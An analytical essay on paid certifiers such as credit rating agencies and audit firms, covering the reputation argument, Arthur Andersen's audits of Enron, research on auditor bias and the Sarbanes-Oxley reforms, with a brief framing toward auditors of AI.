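# Credit rating agencies and audit firms as paid certifiers: how they failed and what follows for auditors of AI

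## What paid certifiers do and why the public relies on them

A paid certifier is an organisation that charges a fee to vouch to outsiders for another organisation's claims. Audit firms vouch for company accounts, and credit rating agencies give opinions on whether borrowers will repay. Banks, pension funds and private savers rely on both because they cannot go through a company's books themselves. In most cases, the company being examined chooses and pays the certifier. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate credit ratings, and Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four", dominate auditing. The law professor John Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, reports that the Big Four audit 97% of Britain's 350 largest listed companies.

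A similar trade has developed around artificial intelligence. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, finds that it includes established audit firms, specialist start-ups and publicly accredited bodies. The audit firms and start-ups work under private contracts with the companies they check, much as financial auditors do.

### What an auditor and a rating agency assert

Each year a company's managers draw up financial statements showing what the company owns and owes, what it earned, and where its cash went. An auditor then gives an opinion on whether those statements are a fair picture, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. "Material" means large enough to change a reasonable investor's mind. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the audit as a review of claims that management has already certified,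 covering both the figures and the internal controls behind them.

The auditor gathers evidence by examining a sample of transactions, writing to banks and customers to confirm balances, counting stock and testing the company's controls. Samples can miss errors and people can forge documents, so the auditor offers only "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty. A clean opinion does not guarantee that the company is free of fraud, that it will survive the year, or that its shares are worth their price, though many readers believe it guarantees all three. Lawyers call the difference between what readers expect and what an audit provides the "expectations gap". Langenbucher notes that auditors' contracts and weak investigative powers give the public no good grounds for expecting auditors to catch every error.

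A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to pay its debts on time. The usual scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and bonds rated BBB or above count as "investment grade". The agency uses the borrower's accounts, talks with its managers and, for complicated securities, statistical models. It generally relies on the borrower's information without auditing it. S&P once described itself as having no subpoena powers, only a right to "express its opinions in the form of letter symbols". The law professor Frank Partnoy quotes this passage in order to dispute it in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999).

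Ratings carry information about risk. Partnoy cites a 1958 study by W. Braddock Hickman of American corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943, a period that included the Depression. The default rate was 10% for bonds with Moody's top grade and above 40% for bonds with the much lower Ba grade. Moody's had ranked the bonds in the right order, but its top grade did not guarantee repayment.

### Why outsiders cannot grade the check

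In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A motorist whose car runs well after a repair, for example, does not know whether the repair was necessary, whereas a buyer can judge a chair by inspecting it and a meal by eating it.

The quality of an audit is hard to judge even compared with other credence goods. If a company's accounts are accurate, a clean opinion is correct whether the auditor spent thousands of hours on them or signed without reading. Careless work can be noticed only when something is wrong with the accounts, and even then a company's collapse does not prove that the auditor was careless, because a good enough forgery can deceive a careful one. Ratings are also hard to check, since a single default does not show that a AA grade was wrong. It takes many bonds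 over many years to show that an agency's AA grades are too generous, and agencies revise their grades in the meantime. Partnoy argues that part of the agencies' good long-run record comes from downgrades made after the bad news was already public.

Coffee concludes that if investors cannot tell a superior audit from a mediocre one, an audit firm gains little by doing superior work and may do better by keeping costs down and clients happy. Regulators who can inspect the audit files do find differences in quality. Members of the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47% in 2014. Coffee notes that these figures depend on how tough the inspectors are and which audits they pick, so they are a rough guide at best.

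### Who pays

Those who rely on a certificate could pay for it themselves. This arrangement is called user-pays, or investor-pays in the case of ratings. The rating business began this way, when John Moody sold his manuals to investors. But a published grade is easy to pass on, so after one investor buys it, others copy it and the certifier cannot recover its costs.

Under client-pays (called issuer-pays when the client issues securities), the party being examined chooses and pays the certifier. Free-riding then stops mattering, because the client wants the verdict to spread. Sound borrowers also benefit from buying a verdict. Buyers who cannot tell good bonds from bad will offer a price for average quality, so a good bond sells for less than it is worth unless its seller can prove its quality. Client-pays therefore has an honest economic rationale, which can explain the rating agencies'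 later switch to issuer fees without assuming bad motives. But it also divides the certifier's loyalty. In Coffee's words, auditors "serve investors, but are hired by corporate management", and management may prefer an undemanding check.

### The reputation argument

The standard explanation for why people trust paid certifiers is that they have a reputation to protect. Partnoy traces this idea to a 1763 lecture in which Adam Smith observed that a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more by appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating.

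The modern explanation comes from the theory of "gatekeepers". Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the word for private parties who do not commit or mainly profit from misconduct but can stop it by withholding their cooperation. The model case is an auditor who refuses to sign. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* (2002) emphasized reputation. It described gatekeepers as professionals who vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify, and who pledge a reputation that they have built up over many clients and that is worth more to them than any single client. Judges have accepted this reasoning. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), Frank Easterbrook wrote that an "accountant's greatest asset is his reputation for honesty" and that joining a client's fraud would be irrational. Accountants have accepted it too. In *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?*, Philip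 Laskawy, who had just retired as chairman of Ernst & Young, told the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation mattered too much.

The argument is really a claim about sizes, and it fits in one line. Suppose a client demands approval that it does not deserve and will leave if the certifier refuses. Honesty pays if

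p × L > F

where p is the chance that the public finds out, L is the value of the business the certifier would then lose, and F is the fees it gives up by refusing. Partnoy states the same condition from the other side: a firm will damage its reputation whenever the expected profit from doing so exceeds the expected loss.

If a client is worth $50 million a year and would stay for another five years, F is $250 million, ignoring interest. With a 5% chance of exposure, L must exceed $5 billion ($250 million divided by 0.05). With a 50% chance, L must exceed only $500 million. Coffee reports that a US court in 2018 awarded $625.3 million against PwC for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. That award was very large for the profession, but it was about an eighth of the $5 billion required when the chance of exposure is 5%.

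If all clients are worth the same and p is the chance of exposure, honesty pays when exposure would drive away more than 1/p clients. That means more than twenty clients at a 5% chance of exposure and more than two at 50%. A firm with hundreds of clients could well lose twenty, so the argument is plausible. But it depends heavily on p, which is low for services whose quality nobody can see.

### What has to be true for it to work

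Investors must notice a bad certificate and trace it to the certifier, which is the difficulty just described. They must then be able to punish the certifier, which they can do only through the managers who hire it. Coffee doubts whether a reputation for toughness still attracts managers, especially when their pay depends on the share price and a lenient reading of the accounting rules would raise that price.

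The threat of losing clients also depends on whether they can switch firms. A global bank may find only one or two other audit firms large and expert enough to audit it, and one of those may already earn consulting fees from the bank that it would have to give up to become its auditor. Coffee suggests that in such a small market, a firm only has to avoid falling far behind its few rivals. If their standards all decline together, each risks losing less business.

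The reputation argument also assumes that a firm acts as a single decision-maker and expects to stay in business for a long time. Langenbucher points out that a firm near its end has little future business to protect, and that individuals inside a healthy firm can profit from being accommodating. A partner's income may depend on one client, while the damage to the firm's reputation falls on everyone else in it. Coffee gives an extreme example from South Africa, where VBS Mutual Bank failed in 2018. According to the investigator's report, the KPMG partner in charge of the bank's audit had borrowed substantial sums from it at below-market rates without the firm's knowledge. The loans gave the partner a personal reason to accommodate the bank, even though KPMG's reputation may have been worth billions.

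Partnoy's more basic objection, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), is that many scholars who favour regulating companies because they think concern for reputation won't keep them honest also assume that it will keep their auditors honest. The two views can be reconciled, since an auditor deals with the market far more often than any one client does, but someone has to show that this difference is large enough to keep auditors honest.

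### Certificates that the law requires

Since the 1930s, American law has weakened the link between trust in certificates and demand for them. After the stock market crash of 1929, the Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require certified accounts every year from companies listed on the exchanges. A listed company must now buy an audit whatever its investors think of auditors, so, as Coffee observes, it is hard to prove that investors rely on audits.

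Ratings gained legal force indirectly, through rules for financial firms. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that banks could value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price but had to write down part of the value of the rest. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as judged by "recognized rating manuals". By Partnoy's account, this ruled out more than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues. In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities brokers must hold to the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a category it created without defining. By the end of 2000 only Moody's, S&P and Fitch held the status. Hundreds of other rules came to use ratings. An article on VoxEU divides them into limits on which securities a firm may hold and capital requirements that fall as the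 rating rises.

Under these rules, the agencies came to sell what Partnoy calls a "regulatory license", a private firm's power to decide what a legal rule will permit or cost. He explains it with an imaginary meat inspector, Upton Sinclair, Inc. At first, butchers' customers pay for Upton's grades because the grades are accurate, and if Upton passes bad meat, its grades lose their value. Then the government bans the sale of any meat without a Grade A seal from an approved inspector. Every seller now needs the seal, whether or not it is accurate. Upton can pass meat full of fat and filler as long as it stays approved, and it can charge more because few inspectors are approved. In the inequality, L has shrunk to the risk of losing official status.

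Partnoy's main evidence is timing. Ratings grew in importance in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, when new rules arrived, even though the agencies' recent predictions had been poor. Their importance changed little between 1940 and 1973, when no major new rules appeared. The timing is suggestive, but both periods of growth followed waves of credit trouble, which might have raised demand for credit opinions even without new rules. There is also evidence that reputation matters. Insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test electrical and other products, and by the early 1920s consumers trusted its label with no legal rule behind it. When a manufacturer gave four of its engineers expensive watches after a product had passed, they reported the gift and he had to take the watches back. Coffee notes that companies still pay more for a Big Four audit than for a smaller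 firm's, which suggests that the names have value beyond legal compliance.

When the law requires an audit, an auditor's refusal to sign is a much stronger threat, because the client cannot lawfully do without the signature. The requirement gives the certifier more power to stop misconduct, though it also reduces the certifier's commercial reason to use that power.

### Not looking, not seeing, not saying

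A certifier can fail in three ways. It can skip or skimp on the tests that would have exposed a problem, test with reasonable care and still miss the problem, or certify despite knowing about the problem or having good reason to suspect it. Deference, which means accepting the client's evidence or interpretation when the certifier should have tested it, can lead to the first or third failure. From outside, all three look like a clean certificate followed by a collapse, but they call for different remedies.

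The inequality above applies when a certifier knows of a problem and weighs it against a known fee. The calculation changes when the certifier is deciding how carefully to look, because it does not know whether there is anything to find. Suppose skimping on an audit saves the firm $5 million, there is a 1% chance that the accounts hide something serious, and half of such cases come to light. A careful audit then pays only if exposure would cost the firm more than $1 billion. An auditor can therefore perform what Coffee calls a "deferential, even cursory" audit without being corrupt, because it has noticed that most clients are honest.

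Failing to detect fraud is a different problem, because no threat to reputation can make an auditor find what a competent search would miss. Partnoy gives the example of Aurora Foods, an American company. According to a 2001 indictment, its managers fooled PwC's auditors by disabling their accounting software and preparing a second set of books. Partnoy thought this fraud would have been very costly for any gatekeeper to uncover.

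At the other end, Linkway Trading, a South African company owned by the politically connected Gupta family, paid 6.9 million rand towards a family wedding, and KPMG's local office approved the payment as a business expense. Coffee argues that an auditor who knows of such a payment cannot claim to have made an honest mistake. Nine senior executives left KPMG South Africa and some companies took their business elsewhere, as the reputation argument predicts, but only after leaked emails made the approval public.

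## Arthur Andersen and Enron, 1997–2002

Kenneth Lay founded Enron, a Houston energy company, in 1985. By 2001 it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five firms that dominated auditing, gave Enron's accounts a clean opinion every year from 1997 to 2000. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a $544 million charge against its earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts). In November it admitted that its accounts had been wrong since 1997, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy.

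Most of the evidence about the audits comes from two investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote *Report of Investigation* for Enron's own board after their lawyers had interviewed more than 65 people. Andersen showed the investigators only some of its working papers and did not let them interview its staff. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee when it backed some of the deals under investigation, though he took no part in the passages that judge the board. Batson (2003) had the bankruptcy court's authority and sworn statements from Andersen accountants when he wrote *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*.

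C. E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, dismissed the first report as "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's directors, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andrews's complaint about the committee was fair, but Batson did not answer to those directors, and he judged Andersen more harshly. He thought the evidence could support a finding of negligence, and also a finding that the firm had knowingly helped Enron's officers to mislead.

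### Chewco and the 3% rule

Enron's trading business depended on an investment-grade credit rating, and Enron already had heavy debts. It therefore financed many investments through separate legal entities and tried to keep their debts out of its own accounts. Under the accounting rules, a company that sponsored such a "special purpose entity" had to consolidate it by default, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. Enron could avoid this only if an independent owner controlled the entity and had invested at least 3% of the entity's capital. That 3% had to be equity, the money that absorbs losses first, and it had to stay at risk, so a guarantee or cash deposit protecting the investor would disqualify it.

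Under the rule, banks could lend the other 97%, and Enron could guarantee the loans. SEC staff regarded 3% as a minimum that might be too low for a risky entity, but Enron designed Chewco to reach exactly 3%.

In 1997 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI. Because control was shared, Enron left JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. CalPERS then agreed to sell its share for $383 million, and Enron needed a new independent partner but could not find one. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran a new partnership called Chewco that took CalPERS's place. Its money came from these sources:

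- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself;
- $11.5 million of supposed equity, or 3% of the total.

Kopper supplied only $125,000 of the equity. The other $11.4 million also came from Barclays, which lent it to two shell companies that stood behind Chewco. The contracts called the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. According to Powers and colleagues, this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI wired to the bank on December 30, 1997. That much of the supposed equity was therefore not at risk. Even if the rest of the Barclays money counted as equity, Chewco had only $4.9 million of outside equity on $383.5 million of capital, or about 1.3%.

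Andersen reviewed the deal at the time and billed Enron $80,000. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the firm had known the $11.4 million came from a large financial institution and had accepted it as equity, but that nobody had told it about the cash deposit. Andersen's working papers show that it knew of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco, which was the source of the deposit, and had traced the payment in JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether this tracing should have led the auditors to the deposit. If Berardino was right, Enron hid the decisive fact, but an auditor who learns that a bank supplied the "equity" has good reason to ask what security the bank received.

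In the same year's audit, Andersen found other problems and proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's 1997 profit from $105 million to $54 million. The Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* recounts that Enron declined to make them and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, even though nobody had deceived the auditors about the $51 million difference.

In the autumn of 2001 Enron and Andersen concluded that Chewco had never met the 3% test. They concluded the same about an entity Enron had used in 1999 to hedge its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. The resulting restatement removed $508 million of profit over four years, about a fifth of what Enron had reported. It also added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt in each of those years.

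### Raptor I: a hedge backed by Enron's own shares

The October 2001 charge came from a different set of entities, the four "Raptors". By early 2000 Enron held large stakes in other companies and revalued them every quarter, counting a rise in value as profit and a fall as loss. The stakes had risen a great deal, and Enron wanted to protect the gains. A company normally hedges by paying a solvent outsider to bear the loss if prices fall. Many of these stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge, so Enron created the Raptors to act as counterparties.

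1. In April 2000 Enron and a partnership called LJM2 set up a company named Talon. Fastow managed LJM2 and had money in it, with the permission of Enron's board. LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon as the outside equity.
2. Enron put in a $50 million promissory note, together with its own shares and contracts for shares that had a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell or hedge the shares for three years, so Enron valued them about 35% lower, at roughly $350 million. Talon gave Enron a note for $400 million in return.
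3. At full market prices, Talon now had about $617 million in assets against that $400 million debt. Enron concluded that Talon could absorb losses of about $217 million.
4. Under an unwritten understanding, Talon could not hedge anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron supplied the money by paying Talon $41 million for an option to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, when the shares stood at $68. Talon then paid $41 million to LJM2.
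5. Talon signed contracts promising to compensate Enron for falls in the value of investments nominally worth about $734 million. In exchange, Enron would give up any gains on them.

LJM2 had put in $30 million and taken out $41 million by the time the hedging began. Enron treated the $41 million as income from the investment, so for accounting purposes the $30 million was still "at risk". But in April 2001 Fastow told LJM2's investors that they had already received their capital back, plus a return.

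Talon could pay Enron only while Enron's shares held their value. A 40% fall in the share price would have removed about $215 million from Talon's assets, nearly its whole capacity, before Talon had paid anything on the hedges. Enron tried to prevent this in October 2000 by promising to make up Talon's losses if the shares fell below $81, which meant Enron was covering the losses of the entity that was supposed to cover its own. The promise also undid part of the restriction that had justified the 35% discount, the source of $187 million of Talon's capacity.

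Enron and Talon dated all the hedging contracts August 3, 2000, although they did not agree on many of them until mid-September. Avici Systems, one of the hedged companies, reached its highest price on August 3, at $162.50 a share. By the end of September the price was $95, and the earlier date let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence explaining the choice of date. Using a single date did reduce administrative work, because Andersen required a new 3% calculation for every new transaction.

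Late in 2000 both Enron's investments and its shares began to fall. Raptors I and III could no longer cover what they owed, so Enron first had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days, which carried it past the end of the financial year. In March 2001 it sold two of them another 12 million of its own shares at a discount, for delivery in 2005, and reported a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million. By September the shares had fallen too far, and Enron closed the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculated what they had done for Enron's profits before tax:

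| Quarter | Reported ($ million) | Without the Raptors ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| October–December 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| January–March 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| April–June 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| July–September 2001, before the closing charge | −210 | −461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

### What Andersen knew about the Raptors

Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and billed about $1.3 million for the work. When Enron's executives presented Raptor I to the board's finance committee in May 2000, their chart listed "accounting scrutiny" as one of three risks. To address that risk, the executives noted on the chart that Andersen and Enron's chief accountant had reviewed the deal. Notes on the presentation papers, apparently in the corporate secretary's hand, read "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". The directors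 approved the deal, partly because they had heard that Andersen was comfortable with it.

Powers and colleagues wrote that there was "no question" that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features of the Raptors. But Batson found that the Enron accountant responsible for them had apparently hidden from Andersen the condition that LJM2 must receive its $41 million first. In other entities, Enron's officers had secretly guaranteed the outside investors' equity, and Andersen accountants testified that they would never have approved the accounting if they had known. Batson responded that the firm had overlooked obvious risks of such deception and should have planned its audits to detect it.

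Even so, the Raptors' designers must have known that Enron's own shares backed the hedges. Accounting principles generally forbid a company to count a rise in its own share price as income, and the Raptors let Enron do much the same thing indirectly. Some people at Andersen saw the problem early. In February 2000 John Stewart, a partner in the Professional Standards Group, the firm's in-house accounting experts, wrote of the plan that became the Raptors: "I believe this SPE is nonsubstantive".

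A memorandum in Andersen's files shows how uncertain the paper record is. The local audit team wrote it about the 45-day guarantee on December 28, 2000, and noted that the team had consulted two partners in Chicago. An amended version dated October 12, 2001 adds that those partners had said the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. If the later version is accurate, the local team accepted Enron's accounting treatment against the advice of Andersen's own experts.

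Andersen may have missed the problems with Chewco, or may not have looked hard enough for them. With the Raptors, it seems much more likely that Andersen knew of problems and did not report them, at least on the central question of whether the hedges had any substance.

### The fees, the firm and the partner

According to Robert Prentice, a business school professor quoted by the Project On Government Oversight, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. He also said Andersen expected its Enron revenue to reach $100 million a year. Batson put the 2000 total lower, at $47.9 million, up from $46.4 million in 1999 and $26.5 million in 1998. By either total, fees had nearly doubled in two years, and Enron had become Andersen's largest client.

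The usual division of fees into "audit" and "other" does not show the conflict of interest well. Batson found that most of the money came from audit-related work and from advice on designing special purpose entities. Enron paid $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals alone. Andersen was therefore auditing transactions it had helped design, and any objection from its auditors would have called the firm's own advice into question.

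Even at $52 million, Enron's fees were less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. The reputation inequality implies that a firm that stood to lose everything should have refused Enron if it saw even a 1% chance of exposure. If the fees had reached the $100 million a year that Andersen hoped for, the threshold would have been a little over 1%.

The career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, "essentially hung on the success of Enron", in Prentice's words, while most of the harm from exposure would fall on the rest of the firm. Robert Conway, a former partner at a large audit firm, has written that partners' job security rests mainly on the clients they bring in. Junior staff also had a reason to stay on good terms with Enron, since at least 86 Andersen accountants went to work there between 1989 and 2000.

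A firm can guard against this by letting people with no stake in the client overrule the partner. Andersen had such people in its Professional Standards Group, and one of them, Carl Bass, challenged Enron's accounting as early as 1999. CBS News reported, from documents released by a House committee, that Enron complained about his criticism and Andersen removed him from the group. The Texas accountancy board later took away his licence over the Enron audits, though the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* describes him as a hero to many accountants. His removal from the group is among the strongest evidence that Enron's influence reached beyond Duncan, since only Duncan's superiors could have agreed to it.

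### The decision to keep the client

In early February 2001, Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the LJM deals, how they affected Enron's income, and how much debt was off the balance sheet. They decided to keep it as a client. An e-mail of February 6 lists follow-up tasks, including suggesting that Enron's board set up a special committee to check whether the LJM deals were fair to the company.

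At this meeting the audit team showed a slide planned for Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw the accounts. It stated that applying accounting rules to Enron's structured deals often required "extreme" judgement. When the team met the committee a week later, the word on the slide was "significant". Duncan may have said "extreme" aloud, since the word appears in his typed notes. Andersen had also calculated how much the disputed methods contributed to Enron's results, but it kept the calculation to itself. Duncan told the directors that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures and would give a clean opinion.

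Batson found that Andersen was similarly reticent on other occasions. In May 1999, an Andersen accountant wrote of the first LJM partnership, "Conflicts of interest galore", and wondered how any director could approve it. Batson found no evidence that Andersen ever conveyed how strong such concerns were.

Andersen's handling of Enron's "prepay" deals is a clear example of deference to a client. The deals were loans in substance but appeared in Enron's accounts as cash from ordinary business, and they supplied all of its $1.2 billion of operating cash flow in 1999. Andersen knew what adequate disclosure looked like, because Aquila Energy, a rival of Enron that it also audited, had disclosed similar deals in an SEC filing. Andersen proposed that Enron do the same. When Enron refused, Andersen gave way, on the ground that the accounts would not be materially misleading without the disclosure.

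In a public statement, Andersen (2002) argued that management was responsible for Enron's accounts, that an auditor only expresses an opinion on what the company has prepared, and that Enron's own directors had waived the company's ethics rules for Fastow. Its account of an auditor's role is correct, but it does not cover the advice Andersen sold on designing the deals.

The SEC later alleged that Duncan had been reckless in not knowing that his audit opinions were false, and he settled without admitting or denying the charge. According to Accounting Today's *In Brief*, his team's fraud-risk questionnaires had recorded Enron's "highly aggressive accounting practices".

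### Shredding, conviction and reversal

On October 12, 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses, an Andersen lawyer e-mailed colleagues a reminder of the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. The SEC opened an inquiry on October 17, and Enron told the audit team about it two days later. Duncan then told his staff to comply with the policy, and they shredded large quantities of Enron papers and deleted files until November 9, the day after the SEC served a subpoena on the firm. Andersen disclosed the destruction on January 10, 2002 and dismissed Duncan. The magazine CFO noted that Duncan had reportedly also received the October 12 e-mail, which made it harder to blame the shredding on a few people in Houston.

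The Justice Department charged Andersen itself with obstructing an official proceeding. Clients had been leaving since the winter, and a Houston jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The SEC does not accept audits from a convicted firm, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2004.

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents, and the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The justices held that the crime required the person to be conscious of wrongdoing and to have a particular official proceeding in mind. The ruling was narrow, and Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* points out that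 it did not decide whether Andersen's actions had been proper in all respects. By then the firm had almost no business left.

Andersen was prosecuted for shredding documents, not for its audits of Enron. A firm that had audited Enron just as badly but kept its documents might have survived with lawsuits and fines. This weakens the case for treating Andersen's end, as many do, as proof that bad auditors suffer through loss of reputation.

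Stock prices test more directly whether Andersen's reputation made its clients' accounts more credible. If it did, the clients' shares should have fallen when that reputation was damaged. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich reported in 2002 that the shares fell over the three days beginning with the January 10 disclosure. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) re-examined the result in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* and attributed the fall to other news on those days and to the industries in which Andersen's clients were concentrated. The evidence that the damage to Andersen's reputation lowered its clients' share prices is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

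### Did consulting fees corrupt audits?

After Enron collapsed, many reformers blamed the consulting work that auditors did for their clients. An auditor that sells other services to a client has more to lose by upsetting it, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 banned many such sales. Researchers could test this explanation because the SEC had just begun requiring companies to publish what they paid their auditors.

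In a 2002 article in *The Accounting Review*, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson studied about 3,000 American companies. They looked for signs of earnings management, which means adjusting accounts to reach a desired profit, because they could not observe false accounts directly. One sign was large "discretionary accruals", the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that a company's circumstances do not explain. Another was a profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work showed more of both.

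Other researchers soon disputed the finding. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) showed that it depended on how accruals were measured. Companies performing unusually well or badly tend to have unusual accruals even without manipulation, and most of the link with fees disappeared once the researchers adjusted for performance. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) instead studied "going concern" warnings, which auditors must issue when they doubt whether a client will survive, and which clients dislike. Among financially distressed companies, those that bought more consulting from their auditors were no less likely to receive a warning.

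David Larcker and Scott Richardson found that audit firms seemed to take more care with clients that supplied more of their revenue. Those clients had smaller unexplained accruals, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*. The researchers read this as a sign that auditors were protecting their reputations.

That measure compares a client with the whole firm, but Duncan's dependence on Enron was local. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) measured each client against the size of the local office that signed the audit, which is closer to his situation. It also found no sign that auditors favoured their largest clients. If anything, auditors treated them more strictly, probably because a large client's failure brings larger lawsuits.

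These studies count against the claim that higher fees mean worse audits on average. They are weaker evidence about an event as rare as Enron. If 1 important client in 200 captures its auditor and the other 199 get extra care, the average will show extra care. Accruals are also an indirect measure of audit quality, and several of Enron's devices were built to produce accounts that looked normal. The prepay deals, for instance, made cash flow look closer to profit, which would have made Enron look better on a test of accruals.

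### Was Andersen worse than its rivals?

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) found that Andersen's clients did not restate their accounts significantly more often than clients of the other large audit firms. A company restates its accounts when it admits that the published ones were wrong. The study covered about 1,000 large listed companies from 1997 to 2001 and controlled for size, region, industry and year. Its result is evidence against the idea that a peculiar culture at Andersen explained Enron, because such a culture should have led to more bad accounts among Andersen's other clients too.

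Companies restate their accounts only after someone finds an error, so restatement counts exclude errors that were never found. An auditor that never challenges its clients could have few restatements, at least for a while. But this would distort the comparison only if Andersen's clients were better at hiding errors than other auditors' clients, and there is no obvious reason to think they were.

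The result is evidence against the theory that Andersen was a rogue firm, but it does not test the conflict-of-interest theory. All the large firms were paid by the companies they audited, and all of them sold consulting. If that arrangement weakens audits, it would have weakened them at every firm, and a comparison between firms would not reveal the effect. Settling the question would require a comparison with auditors chosen and paid by someone other than the client, and the American market had none.

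### Experiments on unconscious bias

In the reputation argument, a bad audit is a decision by an auditor who sees the problem and weighs the fee against the risk. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued instead that people who take a side come, without noticing, to believe what suits that side.

In their experiments, participants read identical information about a company that was up for sale and played the buyer, the seller, or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors first gave their client an estimate of the company's value. They then gave a private estimate, and the experimenters paid them more the closer it came to the view of impartial experts. This gave any auditor who had knowingly skewed the first estimate in the client's favor a reason to correct it.

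The bias remained in an experiment of this kind that Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. The private estimates of the sellers' auditors averaged 30% more than those of the buyers' auditors. If a buyer's auditor thought the company was worth $10 million, a seller's auditor with the same papers would typically have believed it was worth $13 million.

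The participants were not professional auditors, however. They had no accounting standards to apply, no colleague checking their work and no licence to lose. They were also valuing a whole company, which leaves far more room for opinion than checking whether a bank account contains $6.6 million. The 2002 article also reports a separate survey of 139 auditors at one of the large firms, who judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounting complied with the rules. Professional training evidently does not remove the bias. But the imagined clients paid no fees and could not sue, so the survey cannot show how large the effect is in a real audit.

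Participants in the experiments leaned towards their client because they had been working for it, and the size of the fee mattered little. Banning consulting would therefore leave that attachment in place. Having someone else appoint the auditor might weaken it, but an auditor who spends years in a company's offices could grow attached to the company whoever pays.

Unconscious bias could explain some of what happened at Andersen. Powers and colleagues thought the accountants who worked on the Raptors apparently believed they had satisfied the rules, and people who wanted that answer could have persuaded themselves it was right. But unconscious bias is a poor explanation for why Carl Bass was removed, or why the audit committee saw a milder version of a slide than the one shown at an internal meeting. By then, Andersen partners had already noticed the problems and put them in writing.

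## Government inspection of audit firms since 2002

Until Enron collapsed, American audit firms reviewed one another's work under a scheme run by their own profession. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 replaced that scheme for auditors of listed companies. It restricted auditors' dealings with their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules.

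### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The Act bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years, though the firm can keep the client indefinitely. The audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, now appoints the auditor, sets its fee and supervises it.

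These rules might not have prevented Enron's audit failures. David Duncan took over the account in 1997, so a five-year limit would have let him stay until after the bankruptcy. Enron's audit committee already consisted of outside directors, and they accepted Andersen's assurances.

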